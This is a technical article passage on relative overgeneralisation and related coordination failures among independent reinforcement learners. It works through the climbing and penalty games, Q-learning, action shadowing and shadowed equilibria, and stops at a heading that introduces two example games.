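# Relative overgeneralisation and coordination failure among independent reinforcement learners

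## Learning alongside other learners: the games and the basic algorithm

Relative overgeneralisation is a coordination failure among agents that learn at the same time. Each agent comes to prefer its part in a worse joint behaviour because that part earns more on average against the others' varied actions. The group then settles on that behaviour, even though another would give every agent a higher reward. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning study this and related failures mostly in very small games, with two agents and three actions each, where the causes are easiest to tell apart.

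In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) learns by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. Engineers have had some success letting several such agents learn side by side. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) mention a robotic arm, teams of robots that carry loads together, and urban traffic control, but their survey is mainly about why the approach so often goes wrong. It builds on *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998), which supplied the two games that the field still uses as test cases.

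### Games with one shared reward

A joint action consists of one action from each agent, so (a, b) means that agent 1 plays a and agent 2 plays b. In a common-payoff game, every agent receives the same reward for each joint action, so their interests never conflict. Researchers also call these games fully cooperative, identical-interest, team or partnership games. Rewards may be random, in which case the game's table lists their averages.

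A Nash equilibrium is a joint action from which no single agent gains by changing its own part alone. Agents may also randomise, and the definition then applies to their probabilities of playing each action. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, write the condition for two players with strategies π₁\* and π₂\* and expected payoffs U₁ and U₂ as

U₁(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ U₁(π₁, π₂\*) for every π₁, and U₂(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ U₂(π₁\*, π₂) for every π₂.

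Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, though possibly only a randomised one. A common-payoff game always has a non-randomised equilibrium, because the joint action with the highest reward in the table is one. If a single agent changes its part of that joint action, the result is another cell of the same table, and no cell holds a higher reward, so the agent cannot gain. This joint action is called the optimal equilibrium (there may be several, if cells tie for the highest reward). In other games, an outcome that all players prefer to the equilibrium may not be an equilibrium itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, yet each gains by defecting.

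A common-payoff game, in which all agents receive the same reward, can still have an equilibrium that is far from optimal, as Claus and Boutilier's climbing game does.

| Climbing game | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The optimal equilibrium is (a, a), with a reward of 11. The joint action (b, b) is also an equilibrium. It pays 7, and an agent that leaves it alone gets at most 6. The safe-looking (c, c) is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 can move from c to b and raise the reward from 5 to 6. (A third, randomised equilibrium exists, in which both agents play a with probability 5/16 and c otherwise, for an average reward of about 3.4. It matters little here.)

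In the penalty game, k stands for a number that is zero or negative.

| Penalty game | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | k | 0 | 10 |

Here (a, a) and (c, c) are both optimal equilibria, and (b, b) is a poor one with a reward of 2. If one agent aims for (a, a) while the other aims for (c, c), both receive the penalty k, which either agent can always avoid by playing b.

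### Q-learning and exploration

An agent that could see these tables would have little trouble with the climbing game. Reinforcement learners start without them and must estimate from experience what each action is worth. The standard method is Q-learning. The agent stores a number Q(a) for each action a, its current estimate of the reward, and after playing a and receiving reward r it makes the correction

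Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [r − Q(a)].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the newest reward. Suppose that α = 0.1 and agent 1's estimate Q(b) starts at 0. In the climbing game, agent 1 plays b three times while agent 2 plays b, then c, then a. The rewards are 7, 6 and −30, so the estimate moves to 0.7, then 1.23, then about −1.89. With a constant learning rate, Q(b) is a running average in which recent rewards weigh more than old ones.

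For a single agent in a fixed environment the method comes with a guarantee. If the agent keeps trying every action without end and lowers α slowly enough, its estimates converge to the true values. The agent must therefore sometimes choose actions that look inferior, which is what the field calls exploration. Matignon and colleagues describe the two usual rules. An ε-greedy agent picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. With three actions and ε = 0.1 it plays its current favourite about 93 per cent of the time. Boltzmann exploration, also called softmax, grades the choice by the estimates themselves:

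P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σᵤ exp(Q(u)/τ),

where the sum runs over all of the agent's actions u. The temperature τ controls how much the estimates count. For two actions with estimates 7 and 5, the agent picks the better one 55 per cent of the time at τ = 10 and 88 per cent of the time at τ = 1.

Most schedules lower ε or τ over time, so that the agent explores widely at first and eventually almost always takes the action it currently estimates to be best. A schedule is called "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" if exploration falls to zero slowly enough that the agent still tries each action infinitely often. For a single learner, the choice of schedule affects how fast it learns and how much reward it collects while learning, but not the values it finally reaches. This need not hold for two learners, because each one's exploration affects the rewards from which the other learns.

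### Independent learners and joint-action learners

Claus and Boutilier distinguished two ways of applying Q-learning to a group of agents. An independent learner keeps values only for its own actions. It updates these values from the rewards it receives, without observing the other agents' actions, and it may have no information that they exist. A joint-action learner observes the other agents' actions and keeps a value for each combination of actions.

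The difference is plain in a game with two actions each, where matching choices pay 10 and mismatched ones pay 0. If both agents choose at random, an independent learner's estimates for its two actions both approach 5, because each action meets a matching partner half the time. A joint-action learner in the same position learns four values: 10, 0, 0 and 10. It still has to choose an action of its own, though, and for that it needs a forecast of its partner. In Claus and Boutilier's version it counts how often the partner has played each action b, treats the frequencies as probabilities, and computes

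EV(a) = Σ_b Q(a, b) · Pr(b).

It then uses these expected values to explore just as an independent learner uses its Q-values, which is one reason the extra information improved coordination so little in their experiments.

Independent learners need to store far fewer values than joint-action learners. For seven agents with six actions each, Matignon and colleagues count 42 stored values per state for independent learners, six for each agent. A joint-action learner needs 6⁷, or 279,936, and each of the seven agents must keep its own table of that size, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Nash-Q, a joint-action method, also requires each agent to observe the rewards of all the others, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. Matignon and colleagues add that robots often have difficulty recognising another agent's action from sensor data. Independent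 learning is sometimes the only option. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that agents that must learn on the job, without a prior training phase that pools their information, have only their own experience to learn from. Each agent can then run any single-agent algorithm unchanged.

### What the other learners do to the guarantee

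A single-agent algorithm still runs when other agents are learning, but its convergence guarantee no longer applies. An independent learner in effect treats the other agents as part of its environment, and those agents change as they learn. In the penalty game with k = −10, agent 1's action a brings average rewards near 10 while agent 2 mostly plays a. If agent 2 shifts to playing mostly c, the same action brings average rewards near −10, although the payoff table has not changed. Such an environment is non-stationary, meaning that the consequences of an agent's own action shift over time, here for reasons the agent cannot observe. The single-agent convergence proofs assume that these consequences stay fixed, and Ozdaglar and colleagues call the classical framework inadequate for multi-agent learning for this reason.

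Claus and Boutilier argued that, even without the proof, both kinds of learner settle in repeated common-payoff games, provided that the learning rate falls at a suitable pace, each agent keeps trying all its actions with some probability, and exploration fades towards zero. Under these conditions, the probability that the agents are playing a deterministic equilibrium approaches 1. Their argument, which they made only "somewhat informally", is that agents generally need a dense run of exploratory moves to leave an equilibrium, and such runs become ever rarer. At a joint action that is not an equilibrium, one agent that explores while the other stays put will eventually find something better and switch.

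In Claus and Boutilier's run of the climbing game, the two learners first settled on (c, c), for a reward of 5. Agent 1 then discovered that b yields 6 against c. Once agent 1 had switched, agent 2 discovered that b yields 7 against b, and both agents stayed there. (In Claus and Boutilier's layout the second agent chooses the row, so their agent labels are the other way round.) Learning has converged to an equilibrium, as the theorem guarantees, but the agents receive 7 when the highest available reward is 11. Relative overgeneralisation and related failures can all take this form, so a proof of convergence does not rule them out.

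Convergence can also be slow. Claus and Boutilier warned that later switches in strategy take longer as exploration declines, because an agent that rarely experiments is slow to detect that its partner has changed strategy, and a small learning rate delays the correction further.

Leslie and Collins, in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* (2005), later strengthened part of their result by proving that a variant of independent Q-learning converges with probability one in two-player partnership games. It converges to a "Nash distribution", the counterpart of an equilibrium for agents that keep choosing by a smoothed rule such as Boltzmann's instead of always taking the best action. Much less is known about larger groups. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, lists two-player partnership games and two-player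 zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as the only cases with a convergence proof for fully independent Q-learning. This list is somewhat too narrow, since proofs also exist for certain games made up of many two-player games. But Amato still describes it as an open question which assumptions guarantee convergence, and what the learners converge to.

### Games with many states

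A table like those above describes a single situation that repeats. Most tasks have many situations, or states, and the agents' actions influence which one comes next. In a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, the agents in state s choose a joint action, receive a reward, and move to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and on the joint action. Each agent now needs a policy, a rule that gives its action (or its probabilities) for every state, and it tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, in which a reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of its face value, with γ below 1. The Q-learning update gains a term for the value of the next state:

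Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxᵤ Q(s′, u) − Q(s, a)].

An equilibrium is now a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own policy. When all rewards are shared, the best joint policy is still an equilibrium. If agents see only part of the state, each must base its values on its own history of actions and observations. This harder setting is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

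In games with many states, as Claus and Boutilier had foreseen, the value of an action now may depend on whether the agents manage to coordinate later. Convergence is also harder to prove. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) explains that equilibria of the same common-payoff game can differ in value, so repeated updates based on equilibrium values need not shrink the error at every round, as the usual convergence argument requires. Some purpose-built methods do have guarantees. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, gave a form of Q-learning in which agents that are oblivious to one another converge to an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, in a large class of games that includes team problems. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in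 Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, obtained convergence to the team's optimum, by their account the first such guarantee for independent learners in games with many states. Their agents observe the full state, evaluate their current policies with a variant of Q-learning on a fast timescale, and search through alternative policies on a slow one. For partially observable problems, Amato knows of no multi-agent algorithm that is guaranteed to reach the global optimum.

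## Relative overgeneralisation: how averaging hides the best joint action

The term "relative overgeneralisation" comes from evolutionary computation. Wiegand (2003) used it in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* to explain why a family of search methods often failed on fairly simple problems.

### From coevolution to reinforcement learning

An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions and breeds the next generation from the better ones. Cooperative coevolution splits the problem into parts and gives each part its own population. Each candidate is then only part of a solution, such as the x in a function of x and y, so the algorithm must combine it with candidates from the other populations to score it. The score therefore depends on those partners, just as an independent learner's reward for an action depends on what the other agents do.

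Wiegand defined relative overgeneralisation as the behaviour that occurs when populations move towards "areas of the space in which there are many strategies that perform well" with the current partner. In the model he analysed, a candidate's score is its average reward over the entire other population. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, a later paper on the same model, explains that this averaging favours "jacks-of-all-trades" over candidates that excel with the right partner but do badly with most others.

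The model leaves no room for bad luck. The populations are infinitely large, and each candidate meets every candidate on the other side. If xᵢ is the share of candidate i in its population, uᵢ its score and ū the population's average score, then its share in the next generation is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ · uᵢ / ū.

Wiegand ran this model on a landscape with two peaks, one worth 100 and the other 75. Each population supplied one of the two coordinates, with eight possible values. He made six versions, which differ only in how steeply the reward falls away from the higher peak. In the gentlest version, the higher peak covers 43.75 per cent of the grid, and in the steepest 4.69 per cent. Every run ended at one of the two peaks, but as the higher peak narrowed, the lower one attracted more of the runs. The averages in Wiegand's payoff tables show why. Across the partner's eight values, a coordinate of the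 higher peak earns 68 on average in the gentlest version and only 29.6 in the steepest. A coordinate of the lower peak earns 57.5 in both. (On a landscape with a single peak, every run reached it.)

Wiegand also proved that a joint solution is stable in this model if its reward is strictly the highest in both its row and its column. A unique optimum always meets this condition, so populations that start close enough to it will stay near it, but most starting points may lead elsewhere. Wiegand's simulations suggest that the share of starting points leading to a stable solution depends more on the average rewards in its row and column than on its own reward, though he did not prove this. Under the same idealised assumptions, a conventional evolutionary algorithm does not get stuck at a suboptimal solution, because it breeds complete solutions in one population instead of scoring their parts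 separately.

Sean Luke sat on Wiegand's thesis committee at George Mason University, and Liviu Panait worked in the same laboratory. Panait, Luke and colleagues continued the work on coevolution, and in 2006 they applied the idea to reinforcement learners in repeated games. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, give the definition that later papers repeat: agents prefer a suboptimal Nash equilibrium to an optimal one because each agent's action in the suboptimal equilibrium does better against arbitrary actions by the others.

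Some newer descriptions of relative overgeneralisation are less precise. Shi and Liu (2022), in *CURO*, write that the optimal joint action's utility falls below that of a suboptimal one. This cannot literally happen, because the optimal joint action has the highest utility by definition. Instead, the average value of each agent's part in it falls. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, are more accurate when they write that agents learning in isolation undervalue the optimal joint action.

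### The climbing game worked through

Suppose both agents in the climbing game start by choosing actions uniformly at random. Agent 1's action a is then paired with agent 2's a, b and c equally often, so its average reward is (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or −6.33. The same calculation gives the other averages.

| Action | Average for agent 1 | Average for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | −6.33 | −6.33 |
| b | −5.67 | −7.67 |
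| c | 1.67 | 3.67 |

Both agents prefer c by a wide margin. Agent 1 ranks a last, although a is its half of the best joint action. These estimates are accurate, since a is worth −6.33 on average against a partner who chooses at random. They are a poor guide only because the partner will not keep choosing at random.

Claus and Boutilier's learners started in almost exactly this position. Their Boltzmann temperature began at 10,000, so even a 35-point gap between two estimates shifted the odds by less than half a per cent. Claus and Boutilier considered the initial move to (c, c) almost certain. From there, as described earlier, agent 1 switched to b and agent 2 followed.

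How soon the agents take these steps depends on how much they still explore. Take two ε-greedy agents that currently favour (c, c), and write e for ε/3, the probability with which an agent plays each of its two other actions. Agent 1's actions b and c are then worth

b: 6(1 − 2e) + 7e − 30e = 6 − 35e

c: 5(1 − 2e) = 5 − 10e.

Action b is better only if e is below 0.04, or ε below 0.12. At higher rates, agent 2 tries a often enough for the −30 penalties to cancel the one-point gain. Once agent 1 has moved to b, agent 2's expected payoff is 7 − 44e for b and 6 − 7e for c, so it switches to b only when ε drops below about 0.08. Claus and Boutilier made the general point, without these figures, that simultaneous exploration may have to become quite rare before an agent benefits from a step along such a path. The path ends at (b, b), because that is an equilibrium.

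For a to become agent 1's best reply, agent 2 would have to play it often. Let agent 2 play a with probability p and divide the remaining probability equally between b and c. Agent 1's three actions are then worth

a: 11p − 15(1 − p)

b: −30p + 6.5(1 − p)

c: 2.5(1 − p).

For agent 1, action a has a higher average reward than b once p, the probability that agent 2 plays a, exceeds 0.34, but it beats c only when p exceeds 0.61. For agent 2, a beats c only if agent 1 plays a more than about 65 per cent of the time, because agent 2's c earns more. A partner who chooses at random plays a only 33 per cent of the time, and one that has settled on c and explores with ε = 0.1 plays it about 3 per cent of the time. If agent 1 tries a 30 times against the second kind of partner, it can expect to meet a once, b once and c 28 times, for a total reward of 11 − 30 + 0, or −19.

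The threshold also depends on what agent 2 plays instead of a. If agent 2 never plays b, agent 1 does best with a once p exceeds 31 per cent. If agent 2 never plays c, the threshold rises to 73 per cent. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from the −30 that a earns against b.

Wei and Luke's definition, read strictly, does not quite fit the climbing game. The poor equilibrium is (b, b), but action b averages −7.67 for agent 2, which is worse than the −6.33 for a. Averaging leads the agents to (c, c), which is not an equilibrium, and they reach (b, b) only afterwards, through one-sided improvements. Wiegand's definition fits better because it refers to areas. The four cells in which both agents play b or c have payoffs of 7, 6, 0 and 5, so an agent in that part of the table does fairly well whichever of those two actions its partner plays.

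In the penalty game, the same calculation gives a and c an average of (10 + k)/3 each and b an average of 2/3. The poor action b therefore looks best when the penalty k is below −8. In Claus and Boutilier's experiments, the agents reached an optimal equilibrium more often the closer k was to zero. Runs with the same k can end differently because an agent's early rewards depend partly on chance, and a few lucky matches can make a or c look good.

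### The same failure without penalties

Large penalties make the effect dramatic, but it does not require them. Wei and Luke give a game in which no reward is negative.

| Wei and Luke's game | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The optimal equilibrium is (a, a), and (c, c) is an inferior one with a reward of 7. Against a uniformly random partner, either agent averages 3.33 from a, 3.67 from b and 4.33 from c, so this game fits the definition of relative overgeneralisation exactly.

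The gap is much narrower than in the climbing game. If the partner divides its other choices equally between b and c, action a becomes the best reply once the partner plays it 39 per cent of the time, and a random partner already plays it 33 per cent of the time. A pair of learners could plausibly close that gap through a few lucky matches early on, but without luck they do not. In Wiegand's model, when the three actions start with equal shares in both populations, the share of action a falls from 33 per cent to 29, 22, 12, 3 and 0.1 per cent in five generations. Each decline in one population makes action a less rewarding in the other.

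The ranking changes if an agent scores each action by the best reward it can bring. Action a then comes first with 10, ahead of c with 7 and b with 6. Wei and Luke call this maximum-based scoring, as opposed to average-based scoring. The optimistic learners described later score actions by their maximum.

Wei and Luke point out that in games with many states, relative overgeneralisation can also arise through the next-state term of the Q-learning update, which estimates future reward. Suppose each cell of the climbing game gave no immediate reward but led to a state whose value was the number in that cell. The averages would be the same apart from the discount, so the agents would avoid action a even though it never brought an immediate loss.

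### How few actions are enough

Wei and Luke also claim that relative overgeneralisation can arise only if each agent has at least three actions. They suggest this as a possible reason why researchers in reinforcement learning, whose test games tended to be small, took so long to study it. The claim holds in one important case but not in general. (Neither the proof nor the counterexamples that follow come from their paper.)

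Take two agents with two actions each and a common payoff, and write r(a, b) for the reward when agent 1 plays a and agent 2 plays b. Let (a, a) be the optimal equilibrium and (b, b) a worse one. If both agents prefer b against a uniformly random partner, then

agent 1: r(b, a) + r(b, b) > r(a, a) + r(a, b)

agent 2: r(a, b) + r(b, b) > r(a, a) + r(b, a).

Adding the two lines cancels r(a, b) and r(b, a), which leaves r(b, b) > r(a, a). This contradicts the assumption that (a, a) is better. Averaging can therefore mislead one agent in such a game, but not both.

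The argument depends on all of its assumptions. It fails, for instance, if the partner already favours b. In a game that pays 10 for (a, a), 7 for (b, b) and nothing otherwise, a is the better reply only if the partner plays a more than 41 per cent of the time. The argument also fails if the agents receive different rewards for the same joint action, as in the stag hunt, a two-action game discussed in a later section.

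Even with common payoffs and uniform play, it is enough for one of the two agents to have a third action.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −10 | 7 | 0 |

Agent 1 has only two actions here. Its average payoff is −3.33 for a and −1 for b, so it prefers b. Agent 2's three actions average 0, 3.5 and −10, so it also prefers b. They settle on (b, b), an equilibrium worth 7, and miss the 10 at (a, a).

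With three agents, two actions each are enough. Let the common reward be 10 if all three choose a, −30 if exactly two do, 0 if only one does, and 5 if nobody does. An agent that chooses a while its two partners choose at random finds both of them at a with probability 1/4, exactly one with probability 1/2, and neither with probability 1/4. Its average reward is

10/4 − 30/2 + 0/4 = −12.5.

If it chooses b instead, the average is

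−30/4 + 0/2 + 5/4 = −6.25.

All three agents therefore prefer b and receive 5, and none gains by switching alone. The cancellation in the two-agent proof no longer works because the low-reward outcome occurs when two agents choose a and one chooses b, so an agent that chooses a encounters it twice as often as one that chooses b. A small action set therefore does not guarantee protection from relative overgeneralisation when more than two agents are learning.

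### Continuous actions

Many agents choose from a continuous range, such as a steering angle or a motor force. Researchers often train such agents by policy gradient methods, which adjust the parameters of a policy a little at a time in the direction that raises expected reward. Wei, Wicke and colleagues (2018), in *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*, showed that the average over partners reappears in this calculation. For a single state, the value that scales agent i's adjustment is

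Qᵢ(aᵢ) = ∫ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) Q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) da₋ᵢ,

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions and π₋ᵢ for the policies that produce them. This is the continuous counterpart of the row averages in the climbing game. An agent whose partners vary their actions widely will climb towards a broad, low peak, because most of what its partners do still earns something reasonable there.

Wei and colleagues tested this on a two-agent version of Wiegand's landscape, with a narrow peak worth 10 and a broad one worth 0. Three units from the centre of each peak, the reward has dropped by 9 on the narrow one but only 0.8 on the broad one. They trained agents with MADDPG, then a leading policy gradient method, which uses a central "critic", a network that estimates the value of whole joint actions during training. In 50 runs, MADDPG never reached the higher peak. The critic can represent the value of the best joint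 action, but each agent's update still combines its own action with its partner's recorded past actions, which is another way of averaging. Wei and colleagues' own method, which searches the joint actions widely before narrowing its choice, found the higher peak in 72 per cent of runs. This is a single small problem with one state, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how common the failure is. Shi and Liu report that both value-based and policy gradient methods can suffer from relative overgeneralisation in other cooperative tasks.

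The width of the better peak is still decisive with three agents. In *Negotiated Reasoning*, Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023) varied this width while keeping the two peaks at 10 and 0. Wei and colleagues' method earned an average reward of 8.92 at a width of 3, but −0.58 at a width of 2 and −0.34 at 1.5, close to the broad peak's reward of 0. Sheng and colleagues' own method earned more than 9.5 at all three widths, but its agents share random numbers when they act, so they are not independent learners.

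Sheng and colleagues also tested a task that takes place over many steps, in which two particles must reach a landmark together and the agents are penalised if one arrives alone. Two agents control each particle, one moving it horizontally and the other vertically. While all four agents explore at random, a particle that reaches the landmark usually arrives alone, so the agents learn to avoid the landmark. MADDPG finished with an average return of 0.00, compared with 4.76 for the method whose agents share information.

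### Overgeneralisation in training and in execution

Sheng and colleagues proposed splitting relative overgeneralisation into two kinds, because many current methods train agents together and then let them act separately. "Perceived" relative overgeneralisation occurs during training. Each agent has a model of how the others behave, and it suffers from the perceived form if replacing that model with one of their optimal behaviour would bring its plan closer to the best joint policy. "Executed" relative overgeneralisation occurs when the agents act. An agent suffers from it if the team could earn more if that agent knew what the others were about to do.

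The perceived form is close to Wiegand's idea, since an agent that plans against its partners' exploratory behaviour will undervalue actions that need a competent partner. However, Sheng and colleagues' example is weaker than the concept. It has two agents with two actions each, and one agent goes wrong because it expects the other to choose at random. The proof above shows that if both agents held that expectation in a common-payoff game of this size, at most one could be misled.

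The executed form covers a different problem. In Sheng and colleagues' example, two joint actions are equally good and both agents know it, but each picks its half at random, so the halves fail to match half of the time. Most researchers would call this miscoordination, in which agents choose parts of different, equally good equilibria. The agents have not been drawn to a worse equilibrium because it does better on average. Making them value the best joint actions more highly would not help, because they already value them correctly and lack only a way to settle on the same one.

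## Shadowed equilibria and action shadowing: two definitions compared

The definitions of "action shadowing" and "shadowed equilibrium" require different calculations and, for some payoff tables, give opposite answers. Papers on relative overgeneralisation often use both terms as synonyms for it.

### Action shadowing

In 2007, Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, asked what stops a group of Q-learners from reaching its best joint behaviour. One cause is that an independent learner records the rewards of many joint actions under a single action of its own. In the climbing game, the rewards −30, 7 and 6 all go into agent 1's entry for b. Write x for a joint action and Qᵢ(x) for its value to agent i. The value that the agent learns for its own action aᵢ is then

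Qᵢ(aᵢ) = Σₓ Pr(x | aᵢ) · Qᵢ(x),

where Pr(x | aᵢ) is the probability that x occurs when agent i plays aᵢ. This probability depends on what the other agents do, including their exploration. The agent sees only the sum, so it cannot tell a good joint action from a bad one that shares the same entry.

Let âᵢ be the action with the highest Qᵢ(aᵢ), which is agent i's best response to the others' current behaviour. In Fulda and Ventura's definition, âᵢ shadows a joint action x† if

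Qᵢ(x†) > Qᵢ(x) for every joint action x that includes âᵢ.

The agent rules out x† by choosing the action that looks best, and everything it can still reach is worse. The definition uses an average to find which action the agent chooses and a maximum to find what the agent loses by choosing it.

Whether action shadowing occurs depends on the partner's behaviour as well as on the payoff table. Against a random partner in the climbing game, agent 1 prefers c, which yields at most 5. This choice shadows (a, a), (b, b) and (b, c), whose rewards are 11, 7 and 6. Agent 2's c can yield 6, so it shadows only (a, a) and (b, b). Once both agents have moved to b, b still shadows (a, a). If agent 2 always played a, however, agent 1 would also choose a, which shadows no joint action.

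Fulda and Ventura single out maximal action shadowing, in which the shadowed joint action x\* has the highest value, so that Qᵢ(x\*) ≥ Qᵢ(x) for every x. They call it a special case, but any agent that experiences action shadowing also experiences the maximal kind. If âᵢ shadows some x†, the best joint action is worth at least as much as x†, so âᵢ also shadows the best joint action.

Wei and Luke describe relative overgeneralisation as a subcase of action shadowing. This is right when there is a single best joint action, because an agent that prefers its part in a worse equilibrium may have ruled out the best one. But action shadowing can also occur without relative overgeneralisation. In a two-action game that pays 10 for (a, a), 7 for (b, b) and nothing otherwise, an agent whose partner always plays b does best by playing b too. Its choice of b shadows (a, a), although the agent is not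 averaging over different partner actions.

### Three conditions that guarantee the best outcome

Fulda and Ventura proved that a group of Q-learners behaves optimally if three conditions hold together:

1. Each agent has learned an individually optimal policy, meaning a best response to the others.
2. No agent's best response shadows a joint action.
3. Only one joint action has the highest value.

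The theorem applies to "cooperative systems", in which any joint action that is best for one agent is best for all. These include common-payoff games and games in which the agents' rewards differ for suboptimal joint actions.

The proof starts with a single agent i, which by the first condition plays its best response âᵢ. By the second, some joint action that includes âᵢ must be worth as much to agent i as the best joint action, since otherwise âᵢ would shadow the best one. Because the system is cooperative, this joint action is also best for every other agent. By the third condition there is only one such joint action, x\*, so âᵢ is agent i's part in x\*. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so together they play x\*. Since x\* gives each agent the highest value available, it is also an equilibrium.

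If there is a single best joint action, the second condition, "no shadowing", means exactly that each agent's best response is its part in that joint action, which is almost the theorem's conclusion. The theorem is therefore more useful for diagnosis than for prediction. At (b, b) in the climbing game, the first and third conditions hold and the second fails, so action shadowing is the problem to fix. A designer usually cannot check the second condition from the payoff table, because it depends on how the agents will behave. One exception is a task in which every agent has a dominant action, one that is best whatever the others do. Fulda and Ventura point out that action shadowing cannot occur there.

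The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The penalty game violates the third condition because it has two equally good equilibria. Yet in experiments by Matignon and colleagues, plain independent Q-learners with a well-chosen exploration schedule reached one of these equilibria in 97 per cent of 500 runs, even with k = −100.

The theorem also does not show whether learners will ever meet its conditions. Fulda and Ventura designed an algorithm to meet all three and tested it on two agents with five actions each. Five randomly chosen joint actions gave both agents a reward of 25, and the others gave random rewards from 0 to 24. The agents were joint-action learners, which removes the cause of shadowing. When they first explored at random until their value estimates had converged, they consistently found one of the best joint actions. When they learned values and policies at the same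 time, they sometimes settled on a policy before their estimates could distinguish a 25 from a slightly lower reward. Smaller policy adjustments made this less likely. For games with many states, the theorem also assumes that one agent's state never affects another agent's later state, an assumption that robots sharing a workspace would often violate.

### Shadowed equilibria

Matignon and colleagues proposed a definition that involves no averages over the partner's varied actions. It compares how badly things can go when a single agent deviates. Let U be the expected reward, π̄ an equilibrium and π̂ any joint policy. Then π̂ shadows π̄ if, for some agent i and some policy πᵢ,

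U(πᵢ, π̄₋ᵢ) < min U(πⱼ, π̂₋ⱼ),

where the minimum covers every agent j and every policy πⱼ it might switch to. In other words, at least one deviation from the equilibrium earns less than the worst deviation from the other joint policy.

In a two-agent table with deterministic choices, this can be checked directly. Agent 1's deviations lead to other cells in the same column, and agent 2's to other cells in the same row. Randomising cannot do worse than the worst of these cells, because it only averages them. An equilibrium is shadowed if the lowest reward in its row and column is below the corresponding minimum for some other joint action.

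In the climbing game, the reward can fall to −30 if one agent deviates from (a, a) or (b, b), but no lower than 0 if one deviates from (c, c). Matignon and colleagues observe that (c, c) therefore shadows both equilibria, although it is not an equilibrium itself. They suggest that this makes (c, c) tempting to independent learners, and that penalties drive plain Q-learners towards "unshadowed equilibria". The climbing game, however, has no unshadowed equilibrium. Even at the randomised equilibrium, a deviation can lower the expected reward to about −9.4, well below the minimum of 0 for (c, c). Claus and Boutilier's learners ended at (b, b), which is shadowed just as (a, a) is, so the definition does not explain why they ended there rather than at (a, a).

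The definition, read literally, also allows π̂ to be a randomised policy, which makes it too broad. In a game that pays 10 for matching and 0 for mismatching, a deviation from either matching equilibrium earns 0, but a deviation when both agents choose at random still earns 5. Random play would therefore shadow both optimal equilibria, even though the game contains no trap. The comparisons below count only deterministic joint actions as possible shadows, which makes the definition more informative.

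The term's history adds to the confusion. Matignon and colleagues credit "shadowed equilibrium" to Fulda and Ventura and say they used it for the problem of choosing between equally good equilibria. But Fulda and Ventura wrote about shadowed joint actions and treated that choice as a separate problem. Matignon and colleagues add that their own definition is closer to an idea in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners* (Panait, Tuyls and Luke, 2008), which studies learners that forgive low rewards caused by mismatched teammate actions.

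Later papers use both terms even more loosely. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) uses "shadowed equilibria" for the averaging effect, in which good actions look poor during random exploration. It adds that the good actions look even poorer once the agents have learned the worse combination. This happens in the climbing game, where agent 1's action a averages −6.33 against a random partner, but about −27.6 against one that has settled on b and explores with ε = 0.1. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a shadowed equilibrium is the local optimum in which learners get stuck, whereas for Matignon and colleagues it is the equilibrium that is shadowed. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) uses "action shadowing" for poor joint actions pulling down the values of good ones, which describes the cause but leaves out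 Fulda and Ventura's comparison with the best reward still achievable.

### Games in which the definitions disagree

Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made a stronger claim: that relative overgeneralisation occurs "as a result of" a shadowed equilibrium. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats it. If this were right, a table without shadowed equilibria would be safe from relative overgeneralisation. Two small games show that neither property implies the other. (The calculations, and the second game, do not come from any of these papers.)

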